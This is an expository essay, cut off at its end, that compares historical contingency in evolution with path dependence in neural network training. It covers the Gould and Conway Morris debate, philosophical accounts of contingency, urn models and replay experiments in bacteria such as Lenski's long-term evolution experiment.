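# Historical contingency in evolution and path dependence in neural network training

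## Evolution, training and the question of replay

Historical contingency is the dependence of an outcome on past events that need not have happened. Every living species is the product of some four billion years of history, and biologists have argued about contingency for decades because nobody knows how much of that history had to happen as it did. A smaller version of the question has come up in machine learning. Training a neural network is also a long process that involves chance, and two networks trained with the same code on the same data can differ internally. Path dependence is the usual name for this sensitivity of a result to the route that led to it.

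### How evolution works

Most biologists use the word "evolution" to mean change from one generation to the next in how common different gene variants are in a population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolution* describes several ways this can happen, including mutation, natural selection, genetic drift and migration between populations.

New variants come from mutation, which is an error in the copying of DNA. Recombination, the reshuffling of DNA during sexual reproduction, then combines existing variants in new ways. Mutation is random only in the sense that the chance of a given mutation occurring does not depend on whether it will help the organism, harm it or, most commonly, make no difference. Gregory (2009), in *Understanding Natural Selection*, prefers to call this "undirected". Mutations still have physical causes, and some kinds are more frequent than others.

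Selection is the non-random part of evolution. Some heritable traits cause their bearers to leave more offspring, so the gene variants behind those traits become more common. The effect may be tiny in one generation, but it accumulates. Selection could build an eye, which no single mutation could produce, through a long series of small changes that each spread because their carriers out-reproduced their neighbours. Gregory stresses that a trait cannot spread because it may be useful someday. This limit matters a good deal for contingency, because a mutation that would make a valuable adaptation possible a thousand generations later gains no advantage from that now.

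Drift is change caused by luck in which individuals survive and reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates it with a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn. If a proportion p of the balls are red and the person draws n of them, the share of red in the sample typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). With half the balls red, that is 16 percentage points for a draw of ten and 1.6 for a draw of a thousand. Small populations therefore drift much faster than large ones, and over many generations a variant can disappear or replace all the others without selection.

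Even useful mutations are subject to this kind of luck. A new mutation starts out in one individual, which may die young for an unrelated reason. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated in the 1920s that a mutation with a 1 percent reproductive advantage has only about a 2 percent chance of taking over a large population. Selection has a strong influence in the long run, but even in an enormous population, luck partly determines which useful mutations appear, in what order, and which of them survive their first few generations.

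### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. The network takes an input, such as a sentence or an image, as a list of numbers and computes a prediction from it through layers of multiplication, addition and simple non-linear operations. Training is the search for weights that produce good predictions.

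The loss measures how good a model's predictions are, and is higher when they are worse. For a language model that predicts the next word, the loss on one word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

The method for lowering the loss is gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each of them the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The training program computes the slopes and moves every weight a small step in the downhill direction:

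w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L_B(w(t))

Here w(t) is all the weights at step t, η is the step size, and L_B is the average loss on a small batch B of training examples. Using the whole dataset at every step would take far too much computation, so engineers use batches, whose slopes differ slightly from those of the full data. One training run repeats this step thousands or millions of times.

Chance enters training at two main points, the initialization and the data order. The initialization is the network's starting weights, which are random because units in a layer that began with identical weights would all receive identical updates and never take on different functions. The data order is the order in which the training examples arrive, and it is usually a random shuffle. A computer draws both from a pseudo-random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. Running the same code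 with the same seed produces the same network, apart from small hardware effects, while changing the seed puts the run on a different path from the first step.

Engineers also save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, from which training can restart. Developers of large models usually train in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further with a smaller, chosen set of examples or with rewards for good answers. Fine-tuning therefore starts from the weights pretraining produced, much as later evolution starts from existing organisms.

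The likeness between evolution and training is limited. Mutations are undirected, whereas the training program computes each step to reduce the loss. Ordinary training also has one set of weights rather than a population, so it has no inheritance and no drift in the biological sense. But gradient descent, like selection, lacks foresight. Each step depends on the slope of the loss at the current weights for the current batch, not on where the path leads ten thousand steps later.

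### Gould's tape

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould framed the question about evolution in the way people still discuss it. He drew on the Burgess Shale, a small quarry in British Columbia with exquisitely preserved sea animals from roughly half a billion years ago. Gould held that these animals had more basic body plans than all the animals in today's oceans, and that most of those plans soon died out. To decide whether the animals that died out were worse or only unlucky, he proposed a thought experiment in which "life's tape" is rewound to the Burgess seas, everything since is erased, and the tape runs again. If every replay resembled the real history, that history more or less had to occur.

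Gould's own answer was that "any replay of the tape would lead evolution down a pathway radically ...". He imagined that ten designs out of a hundred survive. If the best anatomy wins, the same ten survive each time, but if survival is a lottery, there are 100!/(10! × 90!) possible sets of survivors, which is more than 17 trillion. That figure is evidence against predictability only if survival really was close to a lottery, which Gould offered as a suspicion. He granted that some groups may have had an advantage, though nobody knew how to identify it.

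Gould's better argument that the long-run outcome of evolution is unpredictable comes from his writing on mass extinction. Selection adapts organisms to ordinary conditions, and a catastrophe changes those conditions abruptly. Fish well adapted to a pond all die if the pond dries up, while a lungfish may survive because of a feature that its ancestors evolved for some other use. How well a species does in normal times is therefore a poor guide to whether it survives a catastrophe, and all later evolution has to build on the survivors. The long-run outcome may be unpredictable even if selection is very powerful within each period. Gould insisted that this was different from coin-tossing, because each step has a cause. A historian could explain any replay after the fact just as well as the actual course of life, but nobody could forecast it from the start.

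Gould's reading of the fossils has held up less well than his argument about catastrophes. Palaeontologists have since placed many of the strangest Burgess animals, such as the five-eyed *Opabinia*, among the early relatives of living groups, so the range of lost designs was probably smaller than he thought. His argument about catastrophes doesn't depend on how many designs there were.

### Conway Morris's few destinations

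Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist who had redescribed Burgess animals, came to the opposite conclusion. His evidence is convergence, the independent evolution of similar features in separate lineages. The standard example is the camera eye, in which a lens projects an image onto a retina. Vertebrates and octopuses both have camera eyes, but Conway Morris (2022) points out in *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence* that their last common ancestor had at most a simple eye-spot. By his earlier count, camera eyes have evolved at least seven times and compound eyes like those of insects at least four.

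*Life - just as we know it* (Conway Morris, 2003) offers an explanation for why convergence keeps happening. Conway Morris concedes that the number of imaginable organisms is astronomical, but argues that "the majority of the supposed alternatives simply don't work." For example, a compound eye as sharp as a human eye would have to be more than a metre wide. If physics and chemistry rule out nearly all the alternatives, lineages that start far apart and suffer quite different accidents will still end up at the same few workable designs. Accidents would then affect how a lineage reaches a design, but have little effect on which design it reaches. This is a serious argument because it is compatible with all of the accidents Gould describes.

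Conway Morris also applies this argument to humans. Warm blood, complex vocalization, walking on two legs, tool-making, culture and intelligence have each evolved more than once, so he thinks something like a human was bound to appear eventually. This step is much weaker, because the recurrence of each trait does not show that the combination recurs. If a lineage had an 80 percent chance of acquiring each of the six traits, independently, it would have about a 26 percent chance of acquiring them all. Conway Morris could reply that the traits are not independent because they assist one another. That may be right, but his argument would then depend on that claim rather than on the number of convergences.

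A more general difficulty with the evidence is that many convergences occur between relatives that already share most of their anatomy. The sabre-toothed cats and their marsupial-like counterparts in South America, for example, both inherited canine teeth from a common mammalian ancestor. Conway Morris raises this objection himself and answers it with examples of sabre-like structures in fish and even in arthropods. A list of convergences, however long, also leaves out whatever evolved only once. The eukaryotic cell, the type with a nucleus that makes up all plants, animals and fungi, may have evolved only once, and without it there would be no large organisms to converge. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable*, treats this as the place where his thesis could fail. He answers that the parts were largely available beforehand (bacteria already have relatives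 of the proteins that form a eukaryotic cell's internal skeleton), which makes the step look more likely. He allows that no definitive answer is yet possible on whether the principle holds for the major divisions of life in general.

The two men also disagree about the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago. Gould argued that the extinction of the dinosaurs made the later evolution of large mammals possible. Conway Morris replies that mammals and birds were already diversifying and that the planet later cooled, so warm-blooded animals would have taken over the colder regions anyway, and eventually the rest. In 2003 he wrote that mass extinctions can only delay the eventual outcome; by 2022 he thought that they speed it up, in this case by some 50 million years. He expects the same outcome in both versions. Nobody can replay this history to check, so the thought experiment gives only weak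 support to either side.

Part of the disagreement is about how specifically to describe the outcome. The palaeontologist Foote, who reviewed an earlier book by Conway Morris in 1998, observed that Conway Morris disputes the importance of contingency, not its existence. If the tape were replayed, *Conus*, the genus of cone snails, might not evolve, but predators living on the sea floor probably would. Gould could fully accept this and still think the loss of every actual species, including humans, matters most. In *Replaying Evolution* (American Scientist, 2017), the microbiologist Zachary Blount thinks it far more likely that contingency plays an intermediate role, with some features recurring and others not, and asks which features recur, a question that researchers can investigate.

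### The question for both processes

Gould called his replay experiment decisive and impossible. It is still impossible for the whole of life, though biologists now run small versions with bacteria in flasks. Engineers routinely replay neural network training by changing the random seed or restarting from a checkpoint. Many repeats are possible in principle even for the largest models, but they are too expensive.

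For both organisms and networks, we can ask whether another run would have produced a given structure, such as an eye or a group of units in an image classifier that respond to curved edges. The structure is necessary, in the sense used here, if nearly every history under the same conditions would have produced it. If only some would have, it exists partly because of what happened along the way, even if it now works very well.

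The answer matters because people sometimes infer what a system must contain from the fact that selection or training made it perform well. That inference is justified only if nearly every run that ends in good performance produces the inferred structure, which a single successful run cannot establish.

A comparison of the two processes has to cover the sources of contingency, which include mutation, drift and catastrophe in evolution, and initialization, data order and engineers' decisions in training. It also has to cover whether different histories change only the details of the result or also what the organism or network can do, and how far later evolution or further training can undo the effects of early accidents.

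## What contingency and path dependence mean

Gould never formally defined contingency, and he described his replay experiment in two different ways. In some passages of *Wonderful Life* he restarts the tape "from an identical starting point", while in others he alters an early event "ever so slightly" before running it. Beatty (2006), in *Replaying Life's Tape*, pointed out that the two versions test different claims.

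### Beatty's two readings of Gould

Beatty, a philosopher of biology, calls the first claim the unpredictability version of contingency. It holds that selection alone doesn't determine how a population evolves, since identical populations in identical environments can evolve differently if different mutations occur in them, or the same mutations in a different order.

The second claim, the causal-dependence version, is that the outcome depends on the earlier states of the lineage. Beatty contrasts this with a marble in a bowl. The marble ends up at the bottom wherever inside the rim you let it go, so its resting place doesn't show where it started. Selection for swimming explains why neither whales nor fish have legs, but it has not erased the difference in their ancestry. Whales descend from four-legged animals and still have rudimentary pelvic bones.

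Either version can be true without the other. A weekly lottery is unpredictable, but last week's numbers have no effect on this week's. A train's destination depends on how the track switches are set, but the same settings always send it to the same place. Beatty also describes a combined notion, familiar from the philosophy of history, in which earlier states are necessary (or nearly so) for the outcome but not sufficient.

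Gould's own example of contingency involves both luck and dependence on earlier events. *Pikaia* was a small Burgess animal that Gould took for a possible ancestor of the vertebrates. If it had died out, there might be no vertebrates, and Gould thought that its survival was luck. In a later blog post, also called *Replaying Life's Tape*, Beatty argues that replaying the tape from an altered start leaves out the luck. An experimenter who rewinds the tape and removes *Pikaia* can show that it mattered, but not whether it could easily have died out.

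Wong argues in *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability* that an outcome can depend on an earlier event and still be practically inevitable, because the earlier event was itself practically inevitable. If a train from London to Paris has to pass through Lille, arriving in Paris depends on having been in Lille. But if the trains are reliable, the passenger was practically certain to reach both. Similarly, the argument that someone would not exist if their grandparents had never met shows only that their existence depended on that meeting.

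### Desjardins's account

The philosopher Eric Desjardins uses probabilities to join the two readings. As Ereshefsky and Turner (2019) summarise his account in *Historicity and explanation*, history matters to an outcome when more than one past was possible, more than one outcome was possible, and the probability of a given outcome depends on which past actually occurred.

Suppose a lineage has an equal chance of acquiring mutation A or mutation B first. After A it evolves some trait with probability 0.9, and after B with probability 0.1. Over many replays the trait appears half the time:

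0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

If the two later probabilities are instead 0.55 and 0.45, the trait still appears in half of all replays, but the first mutation hardly matters. Desjardins counts this case as weakly path-dependent and the previous one as strongly so. If both probabilities are 0.5, the first mutation doesn't matter at all, and whatever decides the outcome comes later. How often an outcome occurs across replays is therefore a poor guide to how much it depends on a particular early event. To measure that dependence, an experimenter has to compare replays that share the event with replays that don't.

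On this account, contingency and necessity differ by degree, and an outcome can be contingent however probable it is. If the trait followed A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.9, it would evolve in nearly every replay and still depend slightly on the path. Ereshefsky and Turner think this is right because historians often explain things that were very likely to happen.

Desjardins recognises two ways for history to matter, and Ereshefsky illustrates them in *Species, Historicity, and Path Dependency* (2014). The first is dependence on initial conditions. Someone's chance of dying from radiation after the Chernobyl accident, for example, depended largely on the dose received. The second is path dependence proper, in which events after the start also change the probabilities, and their order may too. A second mutation may be useful only to a bacterium that already has the first,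 so two populations with the same mutations available to them can end up with different traits. Ereshefsky and Turner object that if dependence on initial conditions is enough, almost any explanation in physics becomes a historical one. Blount, Lenski and Losos, in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018), treat both as facets of one thing. The distinction is useful for neural networks because the initialization is an initial condition, while the data order acts along the path, and engineers can vary one without the other.

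### Two urns

In *Path Dependence*, the political scientist Scott Page (2006) separates three cases according to which part of the past matters. Here x₁, x₂, … are the successive outcomes of a process, and G is the rule, possibly a random one, that produces the next outcome.

- **State dependence:** xₜ₊₁ = G(sₜ), where sₜ is the current state, one of a fixed and finite number. Two parties that take turns at the top of the ballot are an example, since only the last election matters.
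- **Set dependence:** xₜ₊₁ = Gₜ({x₁, …, xₜ}). What happened matters, but the order doesn't. A juror who is swayed by how many colleagues have said "guilty" is in this position. (Page's own word for this is "phat", an anagram of "path".)
- **Path dependence:** xₜ₊₁ = Gₜ(x₁, …, xₜ). The order can matter as well, as it would for a juror who gives extra weight to whoever spoke first.

Page also asks whether the past affects only the next few outcomes or also the long-run result. A process can depend on its history at every step and still always end up in the same place.

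The first is the Polya urn. It starts with one red and one blue ball. At each step you draw a ball at random and return it with another ball of the same colour, so a red draw makes later red draws more likely.

Consider four draws, three red and one blue. The probability of red, red, red, blue is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20

and the probability of blue, red, red, red is

1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20.

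The order makes no difference, because the denominators are always 2, 3, 4, 5 and the numerators are the same numbers rearranged. In general, any particular sequence of n draws with k reds has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the chance of getting exactly k reds is

n!/(k!(n − k)!) × k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1).

After n draws, every number of reds from 0 to n is equally likely, so a thousand draws are as likely to give 3 reds as 500. As the draws continue, the share of red balls in the urn settles to a fixed value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Most of the settling happens early. If the first ball drawn is red, the chance that red ends up with more than half the urn rises from 1/2 to 3/4, whereas the hundredth draw moves the share by less than one percentage point.

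The second urn, which Page calls the Balancing Process, starts the same way, but you add a ball of the opposite colour to the one you drew. If red makes up a share r of the N balls now in the urn, the next ball added is red with probability 1 − r, and the average change in red's share is

(1 − 2r)/(N + 1).

This expected change is negative when r is above one half and positive when it is below, so the share tends to one half. For the Polya urn, the expected change is (r − r)/(N + 1), which is zero for every r. Nothing pulls the Polya urn back towards any particular share, so the effects of its early draws last. The balancing urn has just as many chance draws, and they also affect later ones. After a red first draw, for instance, the chance of red on the second draw falls to one third. But these effects cancel out, and nobody could infer the early draws from the final share in a very large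 urn.

Page shows that self-reinforcement isn't enough to make a process depend on its history. Petrol, steam and electric cars all got cheaper and more convenient as more people bought them, and electric cars outsold petrol ones at first. But petrol cars had much stronger feedback, partly because people could carry petrol to a farm in a can, and Page thinks they would win in nearly every rerun of history.

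Under Page's strict definition, the Polya urn is set-dependent rather than path-dependent, because the order of past draws does not affect later ones. Economists commonly use the term "path-dependent" more loosely. *Path Dependence - A Foundational Concept for Historical Social Science*, for example, includes the Polya urn among its models of path-dependent processes. Biologists and machine-learning researchers also mostly follow this looser usage, which counts any lasting effect of the route. Order does matter in an urn that gains one ball of the drawn colour after the first draw, two after the second, four after the third and so on. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, drawing red then blue leaves two red balls and three blue, while drawing blue then red leaves three red and two blue. A curriculum, which is a data order that engineers choose deliberately, makes sense only if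 order also matters in some way to training.

The past affects training and evolution only through the traces it has left in the present weights or genomes, but those traces can easily outlast a training run. Each step of gradient descent depends only on the current weights, the next batch and a few running averages kept by the training program, which sounds like state dependence. Page cites a theorem on such processes. If there are finitely many states, the rules for moving between them never change, and every state is reachable from every other, then early events don't affect the long-run distribution of outcomes. So the effects of history might in principle disappear from a neural network, under suitable rules. But Page adds that with enough states the wait can be so long that the prediction is meaningless, and a network with billions of weights has more possible states than any training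 run could begin to explore.

### Chance, sensitivity and irreversibility

Contingency is different from chance. A coin toss is chancy, but no earlier toss affects it, so it fails Desjardins's third condition. A training run with a fixed seed is a harder case. It involves practically no chance, since every rerun gives the same network, yet the engineer could have typed 43 instead of 42 and got a different one. Beatty has argued in later work that history only matters in a world that is not deterministic. Ereshefsky and Turner reply that an account of historical explanation needn't take sides on determinism. I think the seed is a good example for them, since the result depends on an arbitrary number even though the computation is deterministic. We do need to specify which alternatives count, which Wong calls the modal range. The network is inevitable if we consider only seed 42, but it may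 be highly contingent if we consider all seeds.

Sensitivity to initial conditions means that small differences at the start lead to large differences later, as in the weather. The Polya urn shows that contingency doesn't require this sensitivity, because every Polya urn starts out identical. In Wong's hard case, a system is sensitive to initial conditions but its outcome doesn't vary. Imagine a bowl with two hollows, where a marble settles in the hollow on the side where it is released. Near the middle, a tiny shift in the release point changes the outcome. But if the person releasing the marble always lets go well over to the right, it settles in the right hollow every time.

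*Historicity in biology* (2009), Desjardins's doctoral thesis, treats irreversibility as a separate notion from contingency and path dependence. The marble in the one-hollow bowl can't roll back out, but its position is necessary, not contingent. Which side of the road a country drives on is contingent but can be reversed, as Sweden did in 1967. Most countries never switch, because everybody's cars, signs and habits depend on the existing rule. Page remarks that history would rarely matter if people could undo anything at no cost. So an accident lasts only if something makes it hard to reverse, and expense can be enough.

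### The level of description

Whether an outcome is contingent also depends on how finely we describe it, as with Foote's cone snails and sea-floor predators. Beatty takes another example from work by the biologist Jonathan Losos and colleagues on *Anolis* lizards in Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. Each island has a short-legged lizard with well-developed toe pads that lives on twigs, and a longer-legged one that lives on trunks and the ground. No species occurs on more than one of the islands. Given an *Anolis* ancestor, a twig lizard of some kind looks close to necessary on islands like these, while any particular species of twig lizard looks contingent. With a coarser description, very different animals can fit the same description. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both dig grubs out of dead wood, though the woodpecker uses its beak and the aye-aye uses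 its teeth and a long finger.

Blount and colleagues reviewed many replay experiments on laboratory populations and found that replicate populations usually resemble each other most in overall fitness, less in their underlying traits, and least in their genes. Two populations can be equally fit but carry different mutations. Replicates with similar fitness in the conditions they evolved in often perform differently in other conditions.

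Strong repeatability and strong contingency can appear in the same data. Zion, Katz and Hershberg (2024), in *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, kept five populations of bacteria for years without new food. Excluding bacteria with raised mutation rates, about 88.5 percent of the mutations fell in places in the genome that had mutated in at least two of the populations, although those places make up under 6 percent of the genome. Yet at about a third of these places, having a mutation was associated with having one at another particular place, which suggests that some mutations were useful only after others. The association isn't proof, since the mutations might occur together for another reason. But which genes change can be highly predictable across populations even if what happens next in one lineage depends on the mutations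 it already carries.

Neural networks have the same ambiguity. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, rearranges the weights without changing the function the network computes. Two networks with equal accuracy and different weights may therefore differ in nothing that matters, or they may differ a great deal, for instance in how they handle inputs unlike any in the test. Between the weights and the network's behavior is the representation, the pattern of internal activity that encodes the inputs. *Same features, different encodings*, a 2025 conference presentation, compared networks that had learned three simple tasks by two routes. On one route, performance on new examples improved steadily along with performance on the training data. On the other, it improved only after a long delay. The networks learned the same features but encoded them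 differently, so whether the route mattered depends on whether one compares features or encodings.

### Path dependence in training

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, call training path-dependent to the extent that the details of the training run affect the model's behavior. They were interested in AI safety, and in whether we could learn much about a finished model by inspecting or altering it partway through training.

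They describe two extremes. With maximum path dependence, the circuits (groups of connected units that do a particular job) that form early vary from run to run, last until the end of training and shape whatever the network learns later. With minimum path dependence, the order of learning doesn't matter and later circuits often replace earlier ones, so all runs arrive at much the same model. In one of their examples of high path dependence, early interventions can decide which of two end states the network reaches. They add that the network might be able to move from one state to the other, but training stops before it does. In that case, whether the result counts as path-dependent depends partly on when the engineers stop training.

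The definition covers several properties. Hebbar and Hubinger list eight, including how much models differ across seeds, how much they change with small changes to the setup, and how far they respond to early interventions. They suspect that the eight are correlated, but say this is an unproven hypothesis.

In the comments on the post, one commenter was inclined to bet that there was basically no path dependence, citing the consistency of results between runs. Another objected that such consistency proves little. Suppose that all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts lead to the same end state. A simple deliberate change early in training could still send the network to the rare one. Picking out one possibility in 10¹⁵ takes only about 50 bits of information, since 2⁵⁰ is roughly 10¹⁵, and even a brief change of training method can supply that much. The objector had tried something similar on a small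 network with 500 units per layer. Adding an extra penalty on large weights for about the first 100 steps made the network divide up its inputs differently from one trained without the extra penalty, and the difference was still there 5,000 steps later. This was one toy problem, so it shows that such cases exist but not that they are common.

The first commenter accepted that a deliberate nudge could probably do this, but would not call it path dependence, because the differences between the paths that training normally takes don't affect the outcome. By then the two commenters agreed about the facts but were using "path dependence" to mean two different quantities.

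We can define the variation across seeds and the effect of an intervention separately. Let p be the share of runs, over all seeds, that end with some property when the training procedure is fixed. The variation across seeds is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. Let q be the share that end with the property after engineers change the procedure in some specified way. The effect of the intervention is q − p. In the objector's imagined case, p is about 10⁻¹⁵, so the variation across seeds is practically zero, but q could be close to 1, which would make the effect of the intervention about as large as possible. Similarly, when the right-handed person uses the two-hollow bowl, the marble always lands on the right until somebody moves the person's hand.

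Variation between runs and the effect of an early intervention can also be large together or small together, as the two urns show. Suppose we add ten red balls to each urn before the first draw. The Polya urn already varied widely from run to run, and its average long-run share of red rises from one half to 11/12. In the balancing urn, the share still tends to one half. If a fair coin toss at the end decides the result, variation is as large as possible but no early intervention has any effect.

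Biologists measure the two with different experiments. Blount and colleagues distinguish parallel replay experiments, which start identical populations under identical conditions, from historical difference experiments, which let populations with different pasts evolve under the same conditions. Retraining a network with new seeds corresponds to the first, and changing its early training and then continuing as usual corresponds to the second. If fifty seeds all give the same kind of network, that is good evidence that a fifty-first would too, but much weaker evidence that another laboratory would get the same kind with a slightly different procedure.

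## How repeatable evolution is in laboratory populations

Bacteria, yeasts and viruses reproduce quickly, and many survive freezing, so biologists can replay evolution with them on a small scale. Blount and colleagues reviewed 51 such studies on 17 species. Thirty-five were parallel replays and fourteen were historical difference experiments; a few used more than one design.

Because the populations in a parallel replay start identical and share the same conditions, any differences at the end must come from chance events, mainly which mutations occurred and when. In a historical difference experiment, the populations first evolve separately in the laboratory or live in different places in the wild, and researchers then move them all into one new environment. If they end up alike in some trait, their different histories had little effect on it.

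### The long-term evolution experiment

The best-studied parallel replay is the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE), which Richard Lenski began in February 1988 with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Every day, researchers transfer 0.1 millilitres of each culture into 9.9 millilitres of fresh medium. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which takes about 6.6 generations (log₂ 100). Each flask then holds about 500 million cells.

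Each population began from a single cell, so all the variation that selection has acted on arose by mutation during the experiment. The twelve founders were practically identical, except that six carried a mutation that changes the colour of their colonies on a test plate. The mutation does not affect fitness in the flasks, but it lets researchers count two competing strains separately.

In *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*, Lenski explains that he kept the environment simple to make it unlikely that several lineages would coexist in one flask, since coexistence makes fitness hard to express as one number. Glucose is the only nutrient in short supply, and there is so little of it that the cells stay sparse and their waste products stay dilute. Two lineages nevertheless coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before one died out. When Lenski's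 group restarted forty populations from earlier samples, the extinction did not happen again in any of them. He suspects the cause was impure water, which is harder to control than the nutrients, or a mistake such as soap left in a flask.

The researchers freeze a sample of every population every 500 generations and can revive it later. To measure fitness, they grow an evolved strain and the ancestor together in one flask and compute

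W = ln(final number / starting number of the evolved strain) ÷ ln(final number / starting number of the ancestor).

If the evolved strain multiplies 150-fold while the ancestor multiplies 50-fold, W is 5.01/3.91, or about 1.28. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) shows that this ratio and another common measure, the difference between the two logarithms, can rank the same strains differently. For example, a strain that grows 400-fold while its competitor grows 50-fold has a difference of 2.08 and a ratio of 1.53. One that grows 100-fold while its competitor grows 15-fold has a smaller difference, 1.90, but a larger ratio, 1.70. A claim that two populations are equally fit therefore applies to a particular measure in a particular environment.

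Lenski handed the experiment over to Jeffrey Barrick at the University of Texas in 2022, and Barrick has since brought it back with him to Michigan State University, where it ran for most of its history. Barrick (2025) reports in *Return of the coli* that his team restarted it there on 10 September 2025, at 82,000 generations, and froze the 82,500-generation samples that November. Daily transfers add about 2,400 generations a year.

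### How alike the twelve populations became

All twelve populations became much fitter than the ancestor along similar curves, with gains that were rapid at first and have since slowed but not stopped. According to Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action*, Lenski's group found in 2013 that fitness over the first 50,000 generations followed a power law, under which it rises ever more slowly but has no ceiling. Blount and colleagues note that small differences in fitness between the populations have nonetheless persisted.

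The cells also became larger in all twelve populations. The *Repeatability of Evolution* page on the LTEE website describes this as surprising, since a small cell has more surface for its volume and should be better at absorbing scarce food. Many of the same genes mutated in different populations. In an early count, three genes had mutated in all twelve, though the exact change to the DNA was nearly always different. This makes sense if changes in many places can usefully alter or disable a gene.

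Sometimes mutations in different genes have the same effect. After 20,000 generations, researchers measured the activity of all the genes in two of the populations and found that the two patterns of activity resembled each other more than either resembled the ancestor's. They traced much of the change to a mutation in *spoT*, a gene that helps control many others. Eight of the twelve populations had mutations in *spoT*, but one of the two they had compared did not, so a mutation elsewhere in its genome must have had much the same effect.

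Exact repeats do occur. In 2024, one of the six populations founded with the colour mutation began to produce colonies of the other colour. Barrick found that the original mutation had been exactly reversed, the first such reversal seen in the LTEE. This population has faulty DNA repair and therefore a very high mutation rate, which made the reversal more likely there than in most populations.

Half of the twelve LTEE populations evolved greatly raised mutation rates. Good and colleagues (2017) sequenced whole populations through 60,000 generations and found that two lineages had coexisted for long periods in nine of the twelve, despite Lenski's precautions. Both outcomes may depend on the organism. N’Guessan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*, point out that neither has appeared in laboratory populations of baker's yeast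 in standard media.

The populations differ far more when researchers test them on something other than glucose. After 2,000 generations, their performance varied at least ten times as much on maltose as on glucose, even though maltose is made of two glucose units. Some populations later lost the ability to grow on maltose altogether, through mutations that also made them resistant to phage lambda, a virus they had never been exposed to. The most dramatic difference is that one population evolved the ability to eat citrate, which had been in every flask from the start.

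### Smaller genomes and alternative routes

Whole genomes can evolve in parallel if they are small enough. The virus φX174, which infects *E. coli*, has about 5,300 letters of DNA, compared with more than four million in its host. Bons, Chabas and colleagues (2026), in *Full-length genomes evolve in parallel in a long-term evolution experiment*, let four lines of the virus evolve for 412 generations, moving 2 percent of the viruses to fresh bacteria every 26 minutes. After discarding genomes so rare that they might be sequencing errors, the researchers had about 81,000 genomes of 884 different types. Most types that evolved appeared in only one line, but several complete genomes, identical in every mutation, appeared in more than one. This happened more often than in simulations without selection. When the team ran standard software for reconstructing how viruses spread, the results wrongly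 indicated that viruses had migrated between the lines.

The four lines were less independent than the LTEE populations because they all started from a stock that already contained 53 types, so two lines could reach the same genome partly by inheriting the same type. Even so, the contrast with *E. coli* suggests that exact repeats are rare in the LTEE in large part because so many different mutations are available to a bacterium.

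A mutation that seems almost certain to spread can also fail to do so in some populations. In *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon*, Karkare, Lai and colleagues (2021) studied 24 populations of *E. coli* that had evolved for 8,000 generations on lactose, in some cases alternating with glucose. The gene *lacI* keeps the lactose-digesting genes switched off until lactose arrives. Disabling it in the ancestor shortens the delay before growth on lactose from 5.0 to 3.9 hours, and mutations that disable it are common. The researchers' simulations predicted that such a mutation would take over in more than 90 percent of populations. One had taken over in twelve populations and was present in four others, but none was detectable in the remaining eight.

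Those eight populations lacked the mutation because it no longer helped them, not because of bad luck. When the team inserted it into their bacteria, it gave no benefit or did harm, lowering fitness by 7 percent on average. Earlier mutations had already shortened the delay in another way, to about 3.0 hours, the same as in the populations with a disabled *lacI*. Both groups were equally fit, so the outcome was repeatable in fitness but not in whether *lacI* was disabled.

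### Adaptation, chance and history

Parallel replays show how much chance can separate populations with the same past. *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution* (Travisano, Mongold, Bennett and Lenski, 1995) used the LTEE bacteria to test how much a different past matters. Blount and colleagues call it the first historical difference experiment to measure the effect of history explicitly.

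Travisano and colleagues (1995) took one clone from each of the twelve *E. coli* populations in the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) after 2,000 generations on glucose. From each clone they founded three new populations, 36 in all, which evolved for 1,000 generations on maltose instead. They measured fitness on maltose, and cell size, at the beginning and the end.

The point of having three populations per founder is that it separates chance from history. Let yᵢⱼ be the final value of a trait in population j from founder i. Then

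yᵢⱼ = μ + hᵢ + cᵢⱼ,

where μ is the average over all 36 populations, hᵢ is how far founder i's descendants lie from that average as a group, and cᵢⱼ is how far one population lies from the others with the same founder.

- **Adaptation** is the change in the overall average between the start and the end of the maltose phase.
- **Chance** is the variance of cᵢⱼ. Three populations from the same founder share both their past and their environment, so apart from measurement error, which repeated measurements can estimate, only chance can make them differ.
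- **History** is the variance of hᵢ. It equals the variance among the founders' group averages minus a third of the chance variance, because some of the chance differences remain in an average of three.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two founders have fitnesses of 1.10 and 0.70 on maltose. The first founder's three populations end at 1.30, 1.32 and 1.34, and the second's at 1.10, 1.12 and 1.14. Average fitness has risen from 0.90 to 1.22, so adaptation is 0.32. The chance variance, measured among populations from the same founder, is 0.0004, a standard deviation of 0.02. The two group averages, 1.32 and 1.12, have a variance of 0.02. Subtracting the part due to chance, 0.0004/3, leaves a history variance of about 0.0199, a standard deviation of 0.14. The standard deviation between the founders was 0.28 at the start, so about half the effect of history has gone. All of it would have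 gone if the second founder's populations had also ended between 1.30 and 1.34.

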